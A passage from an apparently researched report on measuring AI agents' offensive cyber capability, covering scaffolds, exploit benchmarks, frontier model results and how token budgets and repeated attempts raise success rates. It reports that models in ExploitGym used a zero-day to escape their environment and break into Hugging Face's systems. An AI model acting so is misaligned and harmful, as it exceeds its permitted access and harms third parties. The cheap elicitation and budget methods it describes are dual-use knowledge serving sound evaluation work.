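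ARTEMIS's checking component also let through false and duplicate findings, which made up five of the 11 submissions from the GPT-5 version. Most of the professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case, the agent reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

Because it worked without a screen, ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw behind a graphical interface until it received hints. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw. Working without a screen also helped ARTEMIS break into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers would not load its page.

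The study did not test whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

### What an adversary could add cheaply

Security researchers designed both Incalmo and ARTEMIS, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from theirs. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) excluded outside expertise and asked how much an attacker could improve an agent using only the model itself, a small amount of computing power and feedback from the tasks.

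One argument against relying on a fixed test is that it measures an agent only as the tester built it, while an attacker can keep changing it. Hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of repeated improvement because success is easy to recognise. An attacker who gains access or decrypts a message knows immediately that the method worked, and can keep the version of the agent that produced it. The prospect of profit also justifies spending money on improvements.

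The team, led from Princeton University, considered five kinds of modification:

- repeated attempts;
- more turns per attempt;
- revision of the prompt after a failure;
- further training on the model's own successes;
- automatic revision of the scaffold's workflow.

An unmodified agent using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download, solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks on a single attempt. The budget for modifying the agent was eight hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor used for AI, which cost less than $36. Within that budget, the best modification raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or roughly eight more tasks.

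Some of that increase comes from comparing one attempt with many, which has little to do with scaffold design. But revising the prompt after each failure produced the largest gain and did better than simply trying again. Automatically revising the workflow also raised the success rate on a single attempt, although results fluctuated from one revision to the next. The model made these revisions itself, so they required no human expertise in hacking.

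The most obvious objection is that real targets don't always allow experiments. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and an agent can't undo the lockout. Wei and colleagues call such targets *stateful* and measure performance on them separately, by success on a single attempt. An attacker facing one has to make improvements beforehand on a copy or a similar target, which uses more computing power. The objection is much weaker for files and programs that an attacker can copy.

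InterCode-CTF's tasks are easy, so it is unclear whether spending $36 would help much on a hard network. Wei and colleagues also forbade tools written by other people, which real attackers can use. They recommend that evaluators at least keep increasing the number of turns and attempts until scores stop rising.

### Ten unknown flaws in Chrome

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) presents AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better ways to organise a team of agents. It runs a harness, uses signals from the target program to diagnose what went wrong, and revises the harness. Using Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in Google Chrome. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

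Google's reward programme for Chrome vulnerabilities accepted all ten flaws, according to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report*. This is much better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, because nobody had planted the flaws for a model to find and Google had its own reasons to check them.

It is less clear how much the harness contributed. The ablations, in which the researchers switched off parts of the search, used a different model and a different test. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, AgentFlow raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.2% to 84.3%. The digest gives these results for partial searches:

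| What the search could change | TerminalBench-2 score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 84.3% |
| Everything except the structure of the team | 76.4% |
| Everything except the tools | 71.9% |
| Everything except the prompts | 51.8% |

Prompt wording mattered most here, and team structure mattered least. The search seems to have scored each harness on the test tasks, so part of the rise may come from tuning to those tasks.

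These figures don't measure how many Chrome flaws Kimi K2.5 would have found in a plain harness. A proper comparison would run the same model in both setups with the same budget and the same access to Chrome. AgentFlow also relies on source code that the tester can build and inspect, so its results may not carry over to closed-source software.

APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) makes the Chrome result look less like an isolated success. In it, a researcher describes using a specialised workflow to reproduce findings from frontier models and discover new zero-days. The models included Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

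O'Connor and Roccia's *Mythos* reasonably calls the model in the Chrome study "mid-tier", but its conclusion that the harness did "the heavy lifting" goes beyond the evidence. The study shows that this model and this harness were sufficient together, not how much each contributed.

### How far the inference goes

A weaker model with a purpose-built scaffold can achieve results that testing the model alone would miss. Incalmo provides the clearest evidence, because small models with the scaffold beat larger ones without it. The Chrome flaws suggest that the same may be true of real software.

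Programming comparisons again conflict on how large the scaffold's effect usually is. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in results across 642 tasks, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of at most eight percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, although tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

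*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% in a generalist scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. The results may disagree because the studies that found small effects mostly swapped one competent coding scaffold for another. A purpose-built scaffold is likely to matter most when the alternative lacks something the task requires, as in the Incalmo experiments.

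Most of the evidence also comes from models that are no longer among the strongest. *Finding the Right Fit* cites research in which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. *Cochise* reports that frontier models can do well in minimal harnesses, while extra layers of abstraction help smaller models attack networks of several machines. In a post that RedGem reproduces, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the simulated networks without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed. The benefit of a particular scaffold therefore probably shrinks as models improve, although a new scaffold might still help a stronger model with harder targets.

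Costs are the least documented part of the comparison. The $15 for an Incalmo attack and the $291 for an ARTEMIS run cover model fees but not the researchers' time. The Chrome paper doesn't report its search cost per flaw, according to the digest. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether a weak model with an elaborate scaffold is a cheap substitute for a strong one or an expensive one that only a skilled team could build. O'Connor and Roccia argue that good harnesses could already produce many of the results credited to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that the main change is "how little engineering it now takes".

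## Frontier models in standard harnesses

Incalmo and ARTEMIS each took a research team to build, but some of the strongest results of 2026 came from just Claude Code or Codex and a short request.

Anthropic used such a setup to test Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with no internet connection. They then started Claude Code there and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and ended with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

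According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In FreeBSD, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a remote attacker complete control of an affected server. It worked for several hours with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Anthropic engineers with no security training also left Mythos Preview searching overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

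Some results took more than a single instruction. With some browsers, the model built the first stage of the attack alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had exploits that required an existing account on the machine, but none that worked remotely. Outsiders could check few of the findings at the time, because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic withheld the details.

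A comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6, is more informative than the individual finds. Opus 4.6 had discovered several flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. These figures count successful attempts, not distinct flaws, and they can't be turned into success rates because Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts. The test program also lacked Firefox's sandbox, so these exploits alone would not take over a user's machine. The difference between the models is still far too large to be luck, and it is a difference in exploitation, since Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself.

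### ExploitBench: the same harness for every model

The Firefox test compares two models from one company, which also ran the test. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compares nine models from six companies on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. V8's normal defences stay on.

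The benchmark has five levels. An agent reaches the first by running the faulty code and the second by making the program misbehave. The third requires some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, and the fourth requires getting past the sandbox. The fifth requires arbitrary code execution, meaning the agent runs code of its own choice. Software checks each level, with no human or model acting as judge.

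Every model runs in the same harness, which is simpler than Claude Code or Codex. It offers six tools, allows 300 turns and does not manage the model's context. In the *baseline* variant, the harness sends no advice during the run. In the *nudged* variant, it sends an automatic message if the agent goes 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, has used three quarters of its turns, or stops early. The messages concern only pace and persistence and contain no hints about the flaw. Lee and Brumley added them because some models had been stopping before they had used all their turns.

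The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws at least one of three runs reached each of the top three levels.

| Model and setup | Control inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, baseline | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, nudged | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, baseline | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, nudged | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
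| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, baseline | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudged | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, baseline | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, nudged | 12 | 1 | 0 | $46 |

The other five models never got past the sandbox.

Anthropic's headline figure is higher. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) combine the two variants and count code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. They add that the only other model to achieve code execution did so on two flaws, using "a proprietary scaffold". That model was GPT-5.5 and the scaffold was Codex, according to the leaderboard figures in *ExploitBench – Real exploitation is a ladder* (2026). Lee and Brumley's paper, dated three days before those figures, reports only one of those two successes.

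The figure of 21 combines up to six runs per flaw, so 18 against 0 in the baseline variant is the fairer comparison. Both models had the same tools, instructions and number of turns, so little besides the model could explain the gap. However, a Mythos Preview run cost about four times as much as a GPT-5.5 run. Anthropic also ran its own models, but it gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

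A few automatic nudges can raise or lower a model's score. With nudges, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on nine more flaws, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight fewer. Technical failures that cut runs short became about three times as common for Gemini, which probably explains some of its drop. Mythos Preview's drop from 18 to 16 could easily be due to chance. No public model achieved code execution because of a nudge, so giving up too early doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

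Inside the sandbox, GPT-5.5 in Codex performed almost exactly as well as the nudged variant. It also completed one attack that the baseline had nearly finished, and cost a fifth as much per run. Lee and Brumley call the effect of Codex "real but small" compared with the gap between models. They tested no other model in its vendor's harness, so Claude Code might have had a larger or smaller effect on Mythos Preview.

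The benchmark soon stopped being hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in September even at its lowest reasoning effort, though OpenAI suspects that the model's prior exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result.

### ExploitGym: each model in its vendor's harness

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) paired models with the harnesses recommended for them, because an ordinary user is more likely to install Claude Code or Codex than a researcher's test program. The benchmark contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code on a separate target and retrieves a hidden string. In the main test, standard defences such as V8's sandbox are off.

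In the table, a *flag* means that the agent retrieved the string. An *intended success* means that it did so using the flaw it had been given. A second AI agent judges this from the record of the run. The researchers then repeated the intended successes with defences on.

| Model | Harness | Flags | Intended successes | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 226 | 157 | 45 |
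| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11 | 4 | 0 |

In the same harness, Mythos Preview had 157 intended successes and Opus 4.6 had 15. In their accounts of this test, Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. That file seems unlikely to explain the tenfold difference.

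More time didn't close the gap either. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour.

GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview in ExploitGym than on ExploitBench. It retrieved nearly as many flags and had more intended successes in the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. The defences probably explain part of the difference, since ExploitBench keeps them on. Turning them on in ExploitGym raised the ratio of Mythos Preview's intended successes to GPT-5.5's from 1.3 to 2.1. Codex may also have helped GPT-5.5, which had to use the plain harness for most of ExploitBench.

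Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, even though it is generally stronger. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task and often stopped after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. A standard harness usually lets a model stop at any point, so a low score may reflect a lack of persistence. However, urging Opus 4.7 to continue barely helped it on ExploitBench, which is some evidence against that explanation here.

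OpenAI and Anthropic turned off their safety filters for the researchers who measured these scores. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take any action in 88.2% of tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

Agents without those protections can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym in an environment with limited internet access. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts that the models used a zero-day to get out and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to solve the benchmark. The models did not need anyone to give them an attack plan or name Hugging Face as a target.

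### GPT-6 Astra in Codex

Both benchmarks supply a known flaw, but in tests published in September 2026, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and the kernel of a widely used operating system. OpenAI did not name either product, to protect users who might still be vulnerable.

The model ran in the standard Codex harness at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. It received source code, working copies of the software and common research tools such as debuggers. The first prompt stated the goal. OpenAI's security experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or influence the direction of the research. OpenAI points out that human researchers normally give agents a good deal of guidance, for example by choosing which part of a program to attack and keeping the agent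 away from dead ends.

Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The adapted attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

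The browser test took two instructions, and a person discovered that the first target was too easy. But the second instruction didn't suggest how to attack, so the test is still good evidence that Astra didn't need expert direction. The tests are weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI mentions several such evaluations but describes only these two successes, so we don't know how often Astra fails. It also doesn't say what the runs cost.

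### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on current software and devices, including databases, phones and routers. Each challenge has a goal that Irregular can verify, such as reading protected data, but no planted flaw or prepared route. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

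| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The failure on every Elite challenge suggests a limit to what the models can do, but seven challenges is a small sample and the difficulty ratings are rough. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular can't know in advance how hard a task without a planted flaw will be, so, according to *FrontierCyber*, it estimates the difficulty before a run and adjusts the estimate afterwards based on what the models achieved.

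Astra also improved on Sol in long, multi-stage operations. In CyScenarioBench, another Irregular suite, it succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The two models scored about the same on short evasion tasks, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol, so a model can improve at breaking into systems without getting better at avoiding detection.

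Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reports two successes against hardened software. The targets were different, and the companies may define "hardened" differently. In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, part of the sandbox was off. OpenAI also allowed web access and dozens of subagents, while Irregular allowed no access to the public internet and doesn't name the harness or budget in its report on Astra. If more agents and more time explain the difference in results, Irregular's tests underestimate what Astra can do in Codex.

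### How simple the setups were

Carlini and colleagues call their Claude Code setup a "simple agentic scaffold", but it chose targets, divided the work and checked results, as purpose-built scaffolds do. The model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Finally, another copy reviewed each report and discarded those that were wrong or unimportant.

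Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The runs uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, as well as several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is the better estimate of what the discovery cost.

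Still, this software is simpler than Incalmo. It contains no attack procedures or information about particular flaws, and a programmer without a security background could write something like it. Anthropic did not test how many flaws the model would have found without the ranking and the parallel copies. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview did well as a single agent in a bare loop, so it evidently doesn't need them to write exploits. They probably matter more for finding flaws, because a large program has thousands of places to look.

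Anthropic used more elaborate software than this plain setup for some of the results it reports for the model. Carlini and colleagues mention scaffolds that its researchers developed to turn flaws into exploits without human intervention.

Astra's orchestration was built into Codex. In the 2025 university network test, Codex soon stopped on its own, and only custom software kept a team of subagents working for hours. Less than a year later, standard Codex could run 64 subagents, and Astra worked on one goal for 29 hours. Both the product and the model had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But a "standard harness" clearly includes much more than it used to, and the shared name doesn't make Codex results from 2025 and 2026 comparable.

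Models probably now do some of the work that scaffolds used to do, such as keeping track of a long task. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. They attribute its skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy".

An attacker doesn't have to build orchestration that comes with a product, but still has to pay to run dozens of agents. The other things the testers supplied are also easy to get when the target is open-source software, since anyone can download the code and practise on a private copy. Closed-source software offers less protection than one might expect. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and it then found exploitable flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

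### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, critics argued that the model mattered less than it seemed. AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, gave code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE reports that all eight models it tried detected the FreeBSD flaw. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

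The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports AISLE's conclusion that many cheap models searching everywhere can find more flaws than one highly capable model whose search is limited to likely locations. If that is right, the ability to find such flaws was already widely available, and a weak model in a good system could have found them first.

An obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by selecting the code. The models also had hints and descriptions of what to look for, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, repeated the experiment with less help. In *Needles and haystacks*, it reports that no model correctly identified the flaw at first, and that none did so reliably even when Semgrep narrowed the search to the function that contained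 it. The models became reliable only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked. Semgrep and AISLE both sell security products, so neither is neutral.

In Anthropic's tests, the model chose where to look by rating the files itself. A weaker model could do the same, or go through every file, but then false alarms become the main problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that AISLE's models recognised the flawed code in 18 of 18 tries but also flagged code without the flaw in 12 of 18 tries. At that rate, the models would produce about 2,000 false reports on a program with 3,000 sound functions. Someone would have to sort through these reports, though there would probably be fewer in practice, because the harmless code in this test was the repaired version of the flawed function and looked very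 similar to it.

How much work the sorting takes depends on the type of flaw. A standard tool can automatically confirm that many errors in how a program uses memory are real. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 flaws of this kind that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox were genuine. A cheap model that raises many false alarms could still be useful if such a tool checked its findings. No comparable tool exists for flaws in a program's logic, such as a way to log in without a password, so sorting those depends much more on the judgement of the model or a person.

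AISLE later offered better evidence for its position. In a follow-up, it reports that its own system searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three more vulnerabilities, without anyone pointing it at the right code in advance. The result shows that Anthropic's search missed vulnerabilities and that a purpose-built system can compete at discovery, but not that small models can do this without such a system.

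Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses exploit development and vulnerability discovery separately. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It finds the advance in discovery much less clear. Organisations reported a much larger number of serious flaws after the model's release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

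This is consistent with the benchmarks, where the largest gaps between models came at the last steps of exploitation. Skill at exploitation also helps rule out false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. AISLE's small models did not build any exploits, so even if they could match Mythos Preview at spotting suspicious code, they would need another way to confirm their findings.

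Strong models raise false alarms too. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false alarm rate of about 30% across its products with Mythos Preview and other frontier models. The rate fell after the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching.

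## Token budgets and repeated attempts

A tester or an attacker with a larger budget can let the same agent run for longer or start it again after a failure, as Anthropic did with its thousand or so runs on OpenBSD. This takes only money and no other change to the setup, whereas choosing tools and building a scaffold take some knowledge of programming, though not necessarily of hacking.

The effect of budget is therefore worth measuring separately from the rest of elicitation. A score from short runs may fairly reflect what a casual user would get from an agent, but it can badly understate what an unskilled attacker with money could get from the same agent.

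### How success depends on the budget

Testers may limit an attempt by tokens, turns, hours or dollars. To find out how much the limit matters, they can set it very high and note when each success comes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran each task several times in this way. They then calculated the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time they had used *B* tokens:

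$$p(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens attempt *i* had used when it first succeeded. The term in the sum is 1 if the attempt succeeded within the budget and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives the success rate at every smaller budget. If the success rate is still rising at the limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

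In AISI's cyber tests, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

$$p(B) \approx p(B_0) + g \log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

where $B_0$ is a starting budget and *g* is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the budget grows 25-fold. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The first 5.4 points cost an extra 2 million tokens. After 50 million, the next 5.4 would cost another 50 million, as much as the whole attempt up to then. AISI chose these numbers as an illustration, and the relation must break down somewhere, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

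If this relation holds, we can learn very little from small budget increases. For example, the increase from $3 to $5 per challenge in *Reveree* was less than one doubling and would add only about four points even at 5.4 points per doubling.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a partial explanation for the steady rise. For each of 78 CTF tasks, AISI compared the tokens used by the successful run that used the fewest with the time a skilled person would need. When the human time doubles, the tokens needed rise by roughly 60% to 100%, so each larger budget lets models solve another group of longer tasks. The variation around this trend is large, but the trend implies that a fixed limit excludes the longest tasks first, and those are most like a real attack.

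### Older and newer models in long runs

Evaluators used to have good reason to keep budgets small. Older agents lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without achieving more. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed. Each tested models released in November 2025 and earlier ones on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

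The newer models kept improving at high budgets, while the older ones gained less. According to AISI, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

These runs were inexpensive. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most of the hard ones, with a few approaching $100. An evaluator still has to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks, which an attacker with one target does not have to do.

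AISI acknowledges that it could not measure how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. All the models ran in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends largely on the model. But the scaffold had to make long runs possible. Both organisations used *compaction*, which condenses the history of a run so that the agent can continue after it would otherwise have run out of context. Spending more money on a run therefore helps little if the harness cannot manage its memory. This is a weak barrier for attackers, since standard harnesses can now manage memory.

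### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

Someone with money to spend can also buy more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task in one attempt, it has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. This is pass@*k* with *k* = 5, calculated from the success rate of a single attempt.

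The formula can mislead when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but after five attempts at each task it has still solved only three. The 83% applies only if the model has a 30% chance on the particular task. The attacker also needs a target that can be attacked again after a failed attempt.

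To estimate whether an attack is affordable, Irregular proposes *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If *c* is the average cost of an attempt, this is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $33 on average, but an unlucky attacker could spend much more. About one in 35 attackers would fail ten times in a row, at a total cost of $100.

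Cost per success tends to be high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that are already following a wrong approach. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending.

But the token budget with the lowest cost per success can be far smaller than the one needed to show what a model can do. Suppose cost is proportional to tokens in AISI's example, and a run of 50 million tokens costs $10. A run of 2 million then costs 40 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, so the average cost per success is $8, compared with $33 for the longer run. An attacker who would accept any of many similar targets would prefer the short runs, but one who needs a particular target may have to pay for long ones. An evaluator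 who chose the budget with the lowest cost per success would miss that threat.

Splitting a token budget into many short attempts helps only if a short attempt is long enough to complete the task. With the same figures, 25 independent attempts of 2 million tokens would succeed at least once 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt that uses all 50 million. This assumes that every short attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the task takes 30 million tokens, every short attempt will fail.

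### Where extra compute helps

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured both ways of using a token budget. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All the models used the same simple ReAct-based scaffold with compaction, and could submit more than one answer.

The table shows two gains, in percentage points averaged over the models. The first comes from raising the usual limit on an attempt to the study's limit, and the second comes from dividing that higher limit among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

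| Benchmark | Usual limit and study's limit, in tokens | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
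| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits are already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. By contrast, HealthBench's usual limit is very low, and a much higher one still made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it is based on only 12 problems.

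On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, models scored much higher with ten attempts than with one. The score counts the best of the ten answers, so a user would benefit as much only if they could tell which answer was best. An attacker usually can, and so can get more of the benefit.

Of the five benchmarks, TerminalBench is the closest to hacking, since the agent works at a command line and can see the results of its commands. Ten attempts did better than a single long one on TerminalBench only when the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, so each attempt seems to need roughly half a million tokens or more before adding another is worthwhile. Newer models gained less from extra attempts, and Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

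McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute is most useful where a model can search, use tools, revise its work and check the result. Hacking fits that description well. They also reanalysed AISI's results on 71 CTF tasks and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, their threshold for "still improving" was only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling, while AISI's illustrative model gains 5.4 points per doubling. The curves had therefore not gone flat, but the result doesn't show that every model would gain much from more tokens.

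On those CTF tasks, newer models solved more of the hard ones, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A large token budget therefore doesn't make an older model perform as well as a newer one, and the gap between them can grow as both get more tokens. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

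Using a single simple scaffold makes these comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how much more a better scaffold could achieve with the same tokens. The comparison of one long attempt with ten short ones also excludes the cyber tests. AISI's cyber ranges provide some of the missing evidence for long attacks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, begins with reconnaissance of a company network and ends with complete control of it. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, tested seven models on it, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, in a simple agent scaffold. They found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%, and noted that doing so requires no particular technical sophistication from the person running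 the agent.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the token budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. If GPT-4o had also improved by 59%, it would still have completed fewer than three steps. Spending more on tokens is a good substitute for an attacker's own skill only when the model is already fairly capable.

A model can complete more steps without completing the attack. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore never have completed the attack, although a single attempt of 100 million tokens sometimes did. On a task this long, extra money is better spent first on a longer run, and only then on repeated attempts.

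In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, and was still making progress at the token limit.

A success rate of three in ten again gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The formula is more reliable here than with an average over a benchmark, because every attempt was at the same task. But with only ten attempts, the rate is very uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts between about 29% and 99%.

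Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part involving ordinary computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

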